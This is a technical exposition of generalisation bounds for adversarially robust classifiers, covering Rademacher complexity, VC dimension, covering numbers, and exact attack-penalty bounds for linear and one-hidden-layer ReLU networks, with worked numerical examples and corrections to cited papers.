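# Generalisation bounds for adversarially robust learning: Rademacher complexity, VC dimension and localisation

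## What does a robust generalisation bound say?

Adversarially robust learning studies predictors whose inputs an attacker may alter after training. The usual example is an image classifier, which can give the wrong label after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. Adversarial training, a widely used defence, searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and fits the model to the altered images. A robust generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse a classifier does on new attacked images than on attacked training images.

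Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) point out in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that adversarially trained networks can classify nearly all attacked training images correctly and still fail on a large share of attacked test images, and that the drop in accuracy from training to test is much smaller when nobody alters the images.

### Robust loss, robust risk and the gap

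Suppose the n training examples are images x with labels y, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A predictor f has a loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and a constant C. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so in that case C = 1.

The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that the attacker may substitute for x. For an image classifier under ℓ∞ perturbations, U(x) is the set of images that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may shift all of them at once. The robust loss is the worst loss in that set, given the true label:

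ℓ̃(f; x, y) = max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y).

With the 0-1 loss, a single misclassified image in U(x) makes the robust loss 1. The robust risk R̃(f) is the average robust loss over the distribution, and the empirical robust risk R̃ₙ(f) is the average over the n training examples. Their difference, R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f), is the robust generalisation gap. The excess robust risk is R̃(f) minus the lowest robust risk of any predictor in a comparison class F.

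Suppose an attacker can fool a classifier on 10% of its training images and 40% of new ones, and could fool the best classifier in F on 25% of new ones. The classifier's robust risk is 0.40, its generalisation gap is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and its excess risk is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

Under this definition, a prediction at x′ is correct if it matches the label of the original x. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls this "constant-in-the-ball" robustness and contrasts it with an "exact-in-the-ball" version, which uses the true label of x′ instead. Under the constant version, even the true labelling rule can have positive robust risk. For example, if the label is the parity of a bit string, flipping any one bit changes it, so the correct rule has robust risk 1. The same problem arises when a few pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The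 exact version avoids this, but a learner cannot compute the exact version's empirical risk from the training sample alone. Gourdeau also proves that, under the exact version, no non-trivial class of functions on bit strings is robustly learnable for all distributions. Most of the literature uses the constant version, which suits problems where the classes are well separated compared with ε.

### The standard theorem

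For a single predictor fixed in advance, the n robust losses are independent numbers in [0, C], so Hoeffding's inequality puts their average within C√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. With C = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.006.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a trained predictor, because training selected that predictor for its low loss on these same examples. The usual solution is uniform convergence, which guarantees that the empirical risk is close to the true risk for all predictors in F at once, including whichever one training returns. If F has N members, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the failure probabilities bounds the gap by C√(log(2N/δ)/(2n)). Going from one predictor to a million raises this bound only from 0.006 to 0.013. Neural networks and even linear classifiers form infinite classes,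 so their bounds need another measure of size in place of log N.

Rademacher complexity is that measure. Flip a fair coin for each training example to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that correlates best with them. The average of the best correlation over all coin flips is the complexity of a class G on the sample:

Rad(G) = E_σ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ, yᵢ).

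A class with one function has Rademacher complexity zero, since random signs have zero correlation with it on average. A larger class is the set of one-sided thresholds on a line, which output 1 to the right of some cut-off and 0 to the left. On two points, they produce the patterns 00, 01 and 11. The highest average correlations these patterns reach with the sign pairs ++, +−, −+ and −− are 1, 0, 1/2 and 0, so the complexity is their mean, 3/8. Including thresholds that face the other way adds the pattern 10 and raises the complexity to 1/2, the maximum for any functions with values in [0, 1].

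In many useful classes the complexity shrinks as the sample size n grows. Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, give the standard example: linear functions whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most B, on inputs of length at most A, have complexity at most AB/√n, regardless of the number of input coordinates.

Now let L̃ be the class of robust losses, one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ̃(f; x, y) for each f in F. Its complexity Rad(L̃) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every f in F satisfies

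R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + 2 Rad(L̃) + 3C√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) state the theorem in this form in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*. Adversarial training tries to minimise the empirical robust risk R̃ₙ(f). This risk contains an exact maximum over U(x), whereas a practical attack finds only some bad x′, so the reported training loss may understate it. The term with log(2/δ) accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample; for the numbers above it is about 0.018. It does not depend on F or ε. The term 2 Rad(L̃) contains everything specific to the predictor class and the attacker. For 0-1 losses it can reach 1, when the class can match every pattern of signs, and the inequality then holds trivially.

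The constants differ between papers. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002), the usual reference for the non-adversarial theorem, puts the factor 2 inside the definition of the complexity and takes absolute values of the correlation. Yin and colleagues write 2B in front of the complexity for losses in [0, B]. The extra B is unnecessary, because dividing the loss by B, applying the theorem for losses in [0, 1] and multiplying back gives a factor of 2.

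### Symmetrisation

The key step in the proof is symmetrisation, which replaces the unknown population average with an average over the data in which each term has a random sign. Δ denotes the largest gap R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f) over all f in F.

Replacing one training example changes every empirical risk, and therefore Δ, by at most C/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies to functions that no single example can change much, and it implies that Δ exceeds its expected value by at most C√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

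To control the expected value, imagine a second "ghost" sample of n examples from the same distribution. The robust risk of f is its expected average loss on the ghost sample. The expected value of Δ is therefore at most the expected supremum over f of

(1/n) Σᵢ [loss on ghost example i − loss on training example i].

Ghost example i and training example i come from the same distribution, so swapping them reverses the sign of the i-th difference without changing the expectation. Multiplying each difference by a random sign σᵢ therefore doesn't change the expectation either. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the expression is at most the sum of a ghost term and a training term. Each term equals the expected Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor of 2.

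The last step replaces the expected complexity with its value on the actual sample. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality does this and adds an error term of C√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). The factor 2 in front of the complexity doubles this term, and adding the same term from the first use of the inequality gives the 3 in the theorem. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* use the same argument with slightly looser constants.

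Yin and colleagues cite a result that the largest gap over the class is also at least of the order of the Rademacher complexity, so no measure of uniform convergence can improve much on it. A large complexity means that some f in the class has a large gap, but training may well return a different predictor.

### Where the difficulty lies

The proof used no property of the loss except its range. For a fixed f, the robust loss is a function of the clean pair (x, y), since it already includes the maximum over the attacker's choices. Independent clean examples therefore give independent robust losses, and a maximum of numbers in [0, C] still lies in [0, C]. The same proof therefore applies to the robust loss, and Yin and colleagues present the robust theorem as a "direct corollary" of the ordinary one.

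The difficulty lies in computing Rad(L̃). A finite class avoids it, since N predictors have at most N robust losses and log N does not grow. In general, the definition now contains a supremum over predictors and, inside it, a maximum over images. When σᵢ = +1, the supremum favours a predictor with a high worst-case loss on example i, so both optimisations raise the loss. When σᵢ = −1, the supremum favours a predictor whose loss stays low over all of U(xᵢ), while the maximum still selects the image with the highest loss. The two optimisations therefore cannot be merged into a single search.

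Many losses have the form φ(y f(x)), where the label y is ±1 and φ is non-increasing. The worst loss over U(x) is then φ applied to the minimum of y f(x′) over x′ in U(x). Talagrand's contraction lemma removes φ from the complexity and replaces it with a factor equal to its Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope. No general lemma removes the minimum.

Suppose the predictors are thresholds on a line and an attacker can move each point by at most ε. If every threshold outputs 1 on the right, the best attack on a point with label 1 always moves it ε to the left, wherever the cut-off lies. The robust loss is then the ordinary loss on a shifted sample that is the same for every predictor, so the classical complexity calculation applies. The analysis is less easy if the class also contains thresholds that output 1 on the left, because the best direction of attack then depends on the predictor.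 In a deep network, the worst-case image depends on every weight. Xiao and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, because the classical calculations work through the network layer by layer and treat the inputs as fixed.

### VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

For 0-1 losses, an older way to measure an infinite class is to count the label patterns it can produce on n points. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. One-sided thresholds on a line have d = 1. Straight-line classifiers in the plane have d = 3, because they can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways. In D dimensions, classifiers that split the space with a hyperplane have d = D + 1.

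Sauer's lemma (also Sauer–Shelah) turns this one number into a count. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

Σ from i = 0 to d of (n choose i) ≤ (en/d)^d

patterns on n points, where the right-hand form holds for n ≥ d. For straight lines and ten points that is at most 176 patterns out of a conceivable 1,024. Growth changes from exponential to polynomial once n passes d. The proof is an induction on the number of points. Delete the last point and keep one copy of each pattern on the others; this set of patterns has VC dimension at most d. The leftover patterns are those that occurred with both labels on the deleted point. If they shatter some set, the original class shatters that set together with the deleted point, so their VC dimension is at most d − 1. Adding the two counts with Pascal's rule gives the lemma.

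By Massart's lemma, a class that produces N patterns of zeros and ones on the sample has Rademacher complexity at most √(2 log N/n). Together the two lemmas give a bound of √(2d log(en/d)/n), which is about 0.07 for straight lines and 10,000 points. Kandasamy's lecture slides, *Statistical Learning Theory*, go through both proofs and also show that no learner can guarantee an excess risk below the order of √(d/n) over all distributions. For ordinary classification, the VC bound is therefore loose by at most a logarithmic factor.

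The slides also use an identity that holds only without an attacker, namely that with labels 0 and 1 the ordinary 0-1 loss equals y + (1 − 2y)f(x). Since 1 − 2y is always 1 or −1, multiplying the random signs by it does not change their distribution, so the loss class has exactly the same Rademacher complexity as the predictor class. The robust 0-1 loss instead depends on the largest output of f over U(x) when y = 0 and on the smallest when y = 1. Both can depend on f at points outside the sample, so the VC dimension of F does not directly bound the number of loss patterns. That requires the VC dimension of the robust losses, called the adversarial VC dimension, which can differ from d.

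### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

Real-valued functions can take infinitely many values, so we count functions up to an error instead of counting patterns. A ζ-cover of a class is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class is within ζ of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the training sample. The covering number N(ζ) is the size of the smallest ζ-cover. For example, the functions x ↦ θx with slopes θ in [−1, 1] and inputs in [−1, 1] have a 0.1-cover consisting of the ten functions with slopes −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9. With k free parameters instead of one, N(ζ) grows roughly like (1/ζ)^k.

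A cover at a single scale ζ is enough to bound the Rademacher complexity. Replacing each function by its neighbour in the cover adds an error of at most ζ, and Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of the finitely many neighbours. For functions with values in [−C, C], the resulting bound is ζ + C√(2 log N(ζ)/n), which can then be minimised over ζ.

Dudley's integral uses all scales together. Kakade, in *Dudley’s Theorem and Packing Numbers*, proves it in the form

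Rad(G) ≤ inf over α ≥ 0 of [ 4α + 12 ∫ from α to ∞ of √(log N(ζ)/n) dζ ].

The proof uses chaining, which takes covers whose accuracy doubles at each step and writes a function as a coarse approximation plus a chain of corrections. The fine covers contain many functions, but the corrections between them are small, and Massart's lemma gives a bound proportional to the size of the corrections times the square root of the log of their number. For a class with N(ζ) of order (1/ζ)^k, Kakade gets 2√(k log n/n) from one scale and a constant times √(k/n) from the integral. The constant is about 10.6, so on these figures the integral gives the smaller bound only when n exceeds roughly two trillion. The integral does improve the rate, and the improvement is larger for non-decreasing functions with values in [−1, 1], where one scale gives order (log n/n)^(1/3) and the integral gives √(log n/n).

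### Gap, excess risk and rates

A bound on the gap does not promise a good classifier. One that answers "cat" for every image is immune to attack and has a gap near zero; with ten equally common classes, its robust risk is 0.9. Excess risk measures the shortfall against the best member of F, and uniform convergence controls it too. Let f̂ be a robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM), a member of F with the smallest empirical robust risk, and let g be the best member of F. Then

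R̃(f̂) − R̃(g) = [R̃(f̂) − R̃ₙ(f̂)] + [R̃ₙ(f̂) − R̃ₙ(g)] + [R̃ₙ(g) − R̃(g)].

The difference R̃ₙ(f̂) − R̃ₙ(g) is at most zero because f̂ minimises R̃ₙ. The uniform bound controls the gap of f̂, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough for the gap of g because g does not depend on the data. Adversarial training only approximates f̂, and its optimisation error adds to the excess risk. Uniform convergence implies small excess risk for f̂, but a learner may also achieve small excess risk in a class where uniform convergence fails.

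A proper learner must return a member of F, while an improper one may return something else, such as a majority vote over several members. Gourdeau explains that in ordinary classification, requiring a proper learner hardly changes the number of examples needed, although it can make the computation much harder. Robust learning, however, may require an improper learner, and the general distribution-free guarantee that Gourdeau cites relies on one.

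All the bounds so far shrink at the slow rate, 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. A fast rate shrinks more quickly, up to 1/n, where the same reduction takes only ten times as much. Ordinary classification has both. *Rademacher Complexity* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) records that in the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about the best risk in the class, reaching excess error η takes on the order of d/η² examples, up to logarithms. In the realisable setting, where some member of the class has zero risk (zero robust risk, when there is an attacker), Gourdeau's survey of the classical results gives d/η, again up to a logarithm. An optimistic rate, or first-order bound, covers the range between these two cases. If L is the best risk in the class, it has the form √(L·d/n) + d/n, up to constants and logarithms. With d/n = 0.0001, the slow rate is 0.01, while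 the optimistic rate is about 0.002 when L = 0.04 and 0.0001 when L = 0. The theorem above cannot give this improvement because Rad(L̃) is computed over every predictor in F, including those that no sensible training procedure would return. Localisation obtains faster rates by measuring the complexity of only the functions with small risk or variance.

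## How does an adversary change the Rademacher complexity of a linear classifier?

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best attack has an exact formula. Substituting this formula removes the minimum over U(x), which blocks the calculation for general predictors. A short argument then gives the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case margins to within a factor of about 2.4.

A linear classifier computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, a weighted sum of the D input coordinates, and predicts the sign of the score. With labels y = ±1, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is correct.

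### The worst perturbation

Suppose the attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. Changing pixel j by δⱼ changes the margin by y wⱼδⱼ, so the most damaging change has size ε and the opposite sign to y wⱼ. It costs the classifier ε|wⱼ| of margin. The pixels don't interact in a linear score, so the attacker does this to all of them at once, and

min over x′ in U(x) of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

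where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by 0.7.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) covers attacks of any norm. If the perturbation may have ℓᵣ norm at most ε, an attacker can reduce the margin by up to ε‖w‖ᵣ*, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1. Here ‖w‖ₚ is (Σⱼ |wⱼ|^p)^(1/p), and ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. The ℓᵣ* norm is the dual of the ℓᵣ norm, so ‖w‖ᵣ* is the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ᵣ ≤ 1. For example, with ε = 0.1 and w = (3, −4), an ℓ₂ attacker moves the input directly along or against w and reduces the margin by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An ℓ₁ attacker changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight and reduces the margin by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

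The penalty depends on w alone. The same w loses the same amount of margin on every image, whatever its label.

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reach the same formula by treating the attacked classifier as a new function of x and y, which they call the supremum transform. The ordinary loss of this new function equals the robust loss of the original classifier. The robust hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖ᵣ*) is convex in w, so a learner can minimise it directly, without searching for adversarial inputs or risking an underestimate of the training loss.

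All of this assumes that the loss never increases as the margin grows, since otherwise the lowest margin might not give the highest loss. The step from margins to losses also requires a Lipschitz loss, which rules out the 0-1 loss because it jumps at zero. The usual substitute is the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin γ, and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, and it is never below the 0-1 loss. Squared error is not monotone, but Khim and Loh truncate it and split it into two monotone parts, one for predictions that are too high and one for predictions that are too low. The split introduces a factor of 2 in the complexity.

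The formula requires the perturbation set to be the same norm ball around every input. Image rotations do not meet this condition. Neither do attacks that must keep pixel values between 0 and 1, because a black pixel cannot get darker. When pixel values are limited this way, the formula overstates the damage, so it still gives a valid upper bound on the robust loss.

### The upper bound

Let F be the class of linear functions with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where p and W do not depend on the data, and let M̃ be the class of their worst-case margins y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε. Let L̃ be the class of losses on these margins. If the loss has slope at most λ, the contraction lemma gives Rad(L̃) ≤ λ Rad(M̃), so we only need to bound Rad(M̃).

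Write u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ for the signed sum of the training images and s = Σᵢ σᵢ for the sum of the random signs. Then

Rad(M̃) = (1/n) E_σ sup over ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W of [ ⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖₁ ].

Without an attacker, only the term ⟨w, u⟩ remains. By duality, its supremum is W‖u‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so Rad(F) = (W/n) E‖u‖_q. For p = 2 and images of Euclidean length at most A, Rad(F) is at most AW/√n, the standard bound for linear classes.

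With an attacker, the supremum of the sum is at most the sum of the two suprema. If s is positive, the best choice for −εs‖w‖₁ is w = 0, which contributes nothing. If s is negative, the best choice is the w with the largest ‖w‖₁ that the constraint allows. That vector spreads its weight equally over all D coordinates and has ‖w‖₁ = W·D^(1/q). The sum s is as likely to be positive as negative, so the expected contribution is half of εW·D^(1/q)·E|s|/n. Since the mean of s² is n, E|s| is at most √n, and therefore

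Rad(M̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εW·D^(1/q)/(2√n).

Yin and colleagues prove this bound without the 2 in the denominator. They use the triangle inequality, which includes the full penalty even when s is positive, although shrinking w in the supremum would avoid it.

Khim and Loh assume that ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, that the dual norm of w is at most M_q, and that images have length at most R. They obtain the bound M₂R/√n + εM_q/(2√n), which has the 2 but no explicit D. The dimension enters through M_q, which must be √D if the only restriction is ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and the attack is ℓ∞. Their stated bound also leaves out the classifier's intercept b, which adds up to β/√n if b can range from −β to β.

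The two papers draw different conclusions from nearly the same term. Khim and Loh conclude that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation error, because the term adds only another quantity of order 1/√n. Yin and colleagues take the power of D in the term as evidence that robust generalisation is hard.

### The lower bound

Yin and colleagues support their reading with a matching lower bound:

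Rad(M̃) ≥ max{ Rad(F), c·εW·D^(1/q)/√n }

for some constant c between 0 and 1. Awasthi and colleagues show that c = 1/(2√2), about 0.35, is enough. The upper and lower bounds then differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2.

The proof uses two symmetries. Reversing all the random signs turns u into −u and s into −s without changing their joint distribution. Replacing w by −w reverses ⟨w, u⟩ and leaves ‖w‖₁ alone. Applying both shows that

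E sup [⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖₁] = E sup [⟨w, u⟩ + εs‖w‖₁].

The average of two suprema is at least the supremum of the average. When we average the two sides, the penalties inside the supremum cancel and leave E sup ⟨w, u⟩, so Rad(M̃) is at least Rad(F), and an attacker never lowers the complexity of the margins. Applying only the sign reversal gives a third expression with the same value, E sup [−⟨w, u⟩ + εs‖w‖₁]. Averaging this with the right-hand side cancels ⟨w, u⟩ and leaves the penalty, which gives the other half of the lower bound because E|s| is at least √(n/2).

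The penalty reduces the correlation when most of the random signs are positive and increases it when most are negative. Since the supremum is taken over the weights, small weights can limit the reduction and large weights can amplify the increase, so the penalty cannot lower the supremum on average.

Yin and colleagues' proof starts from a formula in which pixel j contributes the absolute value of |uⱼ| − εs. When εs exceeds |uⱼ|, the best weight for that pixel is zero, so the pixel should contribute zero. The formula therefore overstates the complexity and supports only the upper bound. Their lower bound is still correct because the symmetry argument doesn't depend on the formula.

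Both extremes can occur with two one-pixel examples, both labelled +1, when |w| ≤ 1 and ε < 1. If both pixels equal 1, the supremum is 2(1 − ε) for the signs ++, 2(1 + ε) for −−, and 0 for mixed signs, so the complexity is 1/2, the same as without the adversary. If both pixels equal 0, the ordinary complexity is 0 and the adversarial complexity is ε/4, which comes entirely from the signs −−.

### How large is the added term?

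For images of 28 × 28 pixels, D = 784 and D^(1/2) = 28. With n = 60,000 training examples, √n is about 245. If ε = 0.1, p = 2 and W = 1, Yin and colleagues' added term is 0.1 × 28/245, or about 0.011. The sharper version is 0.0057, and the lower bound on the complexity is 0.0040.

If the images have Euclidean length 10, the ordinary bound AW/√n is 0.041, and the attacker raises it by 0.0057, or 14%. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, and the added term is half of what AW/√n gives for vectors of that length. The dimension factor converts the limit on each pixel's change into a limit on the length of the whole perturbation. If pixel values stay the same size while D grows, the images get longer at the same rate as the perturbations, so the ratio of the two terms doesn't change. The adversarial term comes to dominate only when the images keep a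 fixed length as D grows. Yin and colleagues kept the length fixed in this way in their experiments with resized digits.

Now let p = 1, so that the constraint is ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. Then q is infinite, D^(1/q) = 1, and the added term falls to 0.0004, or 0.0002 in the sharper version. The term is small because an ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, so limiting ‖w‖₁ to W limits the loss to εW, however many pixels there are. The ordinary complexity for p = 1 still depends weakly on dimension. For pixel values between −1 and 1, it is at most W√(2 log(2D)/n), which is 0.016 in this example.

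However, the class ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 is much smaller than the class ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. It excludes the classifier that puts weight 1/28 on every pixel, which has ‖w‖₁ = 28. Including that classifier requires raising W to 28, which brings the added term back to 0.011. An ℓ₁ constraint therefore helps when a few pixels are enough to classify well.

### Other attack norms

For an ℓᵣ attack and the constraint ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, Awasthi and colleagues replace D^(1/q) by the larger of 1 and D^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), in both the upper and the lower bound. With D = 784 the factors are:

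| Attack | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| ℓ₂ | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor is 1 exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, or equivalently p ≤ r*. Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing the constraint on w to meet this condition, for example by penalising the dual of the attack norm. The table doesn't rank the attacks by strength, because ε means something different in each row. For p = 2, an ℓ₂ attacker with a budget of 2.8, the ℓ₂ length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation in the example above, adds the same 0.0057.

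They also tighten the ordinary term for p between 1 and 2. The older bound takes the ℓ_q norm of each image and combines these norms across the sample. The new bound takes the Euclidean length of each pixel's values across the sample, then the ℓ_q norm over pixels. This quantity is never larger than the older one when q ≥ 2, and neither is the constant that multiplies it. The two bounds are equal at p = 2. For example, suppose p = 4/3, so q = 4, and the sample is sixteen images of sixteen pixels, where each image has a 1 in a different pixel and 0 elsewhere. The older bound is then 6.9W/n, the new one is 2.6W/n, and the exact complexity is 2W/n.

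### Several classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector wₖ per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of an example with label y over class k is ⟨w_y − wₖ, x⟩. This margin is again linear in x, so an ℓ∞ attacker lowers it by ε‖w_y − wₖ‖₁. The robust margin is the smallest of these reduced margins over all k ≠ y.

Suppose every wₖ has ‖wₖ‖ₚ ≤ W. The proof by Yin and colleagues then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error rate is at most the share of training examples with robust margin at most γ, plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), plus

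(4WK/γ) · [ ε√K·D^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) Σₖ E‖Σ over i with yᵢ = k of σᵢxᵢ‖_q ].

The printed theorem has the coefficient 2WK/γ, but the proof derives that coefficient for Rad(L̃). The standard theorem doubles Rad(L̃), so the coefficient should be 4WK/γ. The factor K comes from writing the ramp loss of the smallest margin as the maximum of K ramp losses and adding their complexities. The factor √K comes from splitting the sample by label.

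For ten classes, γ = 1 and the earlier values with p = 2, the attack term alone is 1.4, so the bound is uninformative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Part of this looseness is probably an artefact of the proof. At ε = 0 the bound does not reduce to the ordinary multi-class bound quoted in the same paper, which has no √K factor, and there is no matching lower bound for K classes.

Khim and Loh's multi-class bound has an attack term of 4KεM_q/(γ√n), which is 0.46 when M_q = 28 and grows like K instead of K^(3/2). They obtain it by letting the attacker perturb each class score separately, which reduces the margin by ε(‖w_y‖₁ + ‖wₖ‖₁) instead of ε‖w_y − wₖ‖₁. If two weight vectors differ in only one pixel, a real attacker can hardly change the margin between the two classes, but the separate penalties do not shrink. The smaller complexity term therefore comes with a larger training loss.

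### What the lower bound implies for a trained classifier

A large Rademacher complexity does not imply that the trained classifier has a large generalisation gap, and for linear classifiers it does not imply that any classifier in the class has one. For example, in the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1, every function has zero gap because its training average equals its true mean. The Rademacher complexity of this class is still about 0.4/√n, because the constant 1 attains the supremum whenever the random signs have a positive sum.

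For a fixed w, the attacker's penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same on every example. If the loss is linear over all the margins that occur, as the hinge loss is when every clean margin is below 1, the penalty cancels from R̃(w) − R̃ₙ(w). The robust gap then equals the ordinary gap for every w, whatever ε and D are. Yin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the largest gap, but it holds only up to a correction, the largest mean in the class divided by √n, and the term εW·D^(1/q)/√n is of the same order as that correction.

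A loss with a kink lets the penalty affect the gap, but only to a limited extent. For the ramp loss with p = 2 and images of length at most A, no clean margin exceeds AW, so once ε‖w‖₁ reaches AW, every loss is 1 and a larger penalty changes nothing. Treating the penalty as a free constant between 0 and AW can only enlarge the class. Repeating the upper-bound calculation for this larger class shows that the complexity of the robust losses is at most 1.5AW/(γ√n), compared with AW/(γ√n) for the ordinary losses. D affects this bound only through A.

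If ε is at least as large as every pixel value, the attacker can set every pixel of any image to zero. All robust losses are then 1, so Rad(L̃) and the generalisation gap are both zero, while the added term in Rad(M̃) keeps growing with ε. An attacker can therefore lower the complexity of the losses, even though it never lowers that of the margins.

An adversary affects a linear classifier mainly by raising its training loss. Khim and Loh show that an attack raises the average hinge loss on the training sample by at most ε‖w‖ᵣ* times the share of examples whose attacked margin is below 1. The attack also increases the complexity term indirectly, because that term is proportional to W/γ. With weight 1/28 on each of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, a clean margin of 4 shrinks to 1.2. Keeping the ramp loss at zero on that example requires lowering γ from 4 to 1.2, which makes the complexity term 3.3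 times as large.

There is also evidence of hardness that doesn't depend on Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues on telling apart two spherical Gaussian distributions in D dimensions. Ordinary classification needs only a constant number of examples, but robust classification needs on the order of √D. This lower bound limits the robust risk a learner can reach on this problem, even if the learner's generalisation gap is small.

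## How far do closed forms and surrogate losses reach for neural networks?

A neural network applies a nonlinear function between layers of weighted sums. A change to the image that moves one unit's output towards a wrong classification may move another's towards the correct one, so the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers no longer gives the worst perturbation. Awasthi and colleagues analysed the worst perturbation directly, but only for networks with up to one hidden layer. Other researchers replaced the robust loss with a surrogate loss, which is easier to analyse because it contains no maximum over U(x).

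### A single unit

The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ρ(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a classifier consists of one such unit, with score ρ(⟨w, x⟩). The score never falls when ⟨w, x⟩ rises, so the attacker's best perturbation is the same as against a linear classifier. The worst-case margin is

y·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − yε‖w‖ᵣ*).

For weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, Awasthi and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of these margins by the sum of two terms. The first is the attack term from the linear case, (εW/(2√n)) · max(1, D^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)). The second is the ordinary linear complexity, computed without the examples that have label +1 and ℓᵣ norm at most ε. An attacker can turn any of those examples into all zeros, and the unit then outputs 0 whatever its weights are. Few real images have a norm that small, so in practice the bound is the same as the linear one.

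The lower bound depends on how many examples keep the unit active under attack. Let w* be the vector with ‖w*‖ₚ = 1 that has the largest dual norm, and suppose the attacked score of w* exceeds τε‖w*‖ᵣ* on k of the n examples. The complexity is then at least τεW√k/(2√2·n) times the same power of D. (The paper prints k instead of √k, but the preceding line is the square root of a sum of k equal squares, which gives √k.) If k is a fixed share of n, the lower bound matches the attack term up to a constant. For an ℓ∞ attack with p = 2, τ < 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, w* can weight all pixels equally. Every example with label −1 then counts towards k, and an example with label +1 counts if its average brightness exceeds (1 + τ)ε.

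### One hidden layer

With m hidden units, the score is Σⱼ uⱼρ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩). Suppose that Σⱼ|uⱼ| ≤ Λ, that every ‖wⱼ‖ₚ ≤ W, and that no image has ℓᵣ norm above A. The bound of Awasthi and colleagues is then

[WΛ(A + ε)/√n] · max(1, D^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) · (1 + √(D(m + 1) log 36)).

The bound also holds for other functions ρ with slope at most 1 and ρ(0) = 0. The network has Dm + m weights, so the last factor is roughly the square root of the number of weights. Choosing p ≤ r* removes the power of D in the middle factor, as in the linear case, but leaves the √D in the last factor.

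For example, the bound is 2.4 for a network with 100 hidden units and 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, p = 1 and W = Λ = 1. Scores in this class never exceed 1.1 in absolute value, even on attacked images, so the complexity is at most 1.1 for any sample. The bound falls below 1.1 only with more than about 285,000 training images.

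To remove D and m from the bound, Awasthi and colleagues study the worst perturbation of a ReLU network more closely. They prove that some worst perturbation uses the whole budget ε whenever the image has norm at least ε or the network has fewer hidden units than pixels. For ℓ₂ attacks they also give a formula, but it is a closed form only if we already know which hidden units have positive, zero and negative inputs at the attacked image. There are up to 3^m ways to divide the units into these three groups. For an example with label +1, the attacker uses part of the budget to bring the inputs of the zero group exactly to zero, and the rest to move against the combined weights of the positive group in directions that leave the zero group unchanged.

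The resulting bound depends on how these patterns partition the training examples. For fixed weights, two examples are in the same set if their attacked versions produce the same three groups of units. Let Π be the largest number of sets that any choice of weights produces, and let C be the number of different partitions that arise as the weights vary. The factor containing √(D(m + 1)) then becomes C√Π. Awasthi and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, Π is at most m raised to a power of order 1/ε².

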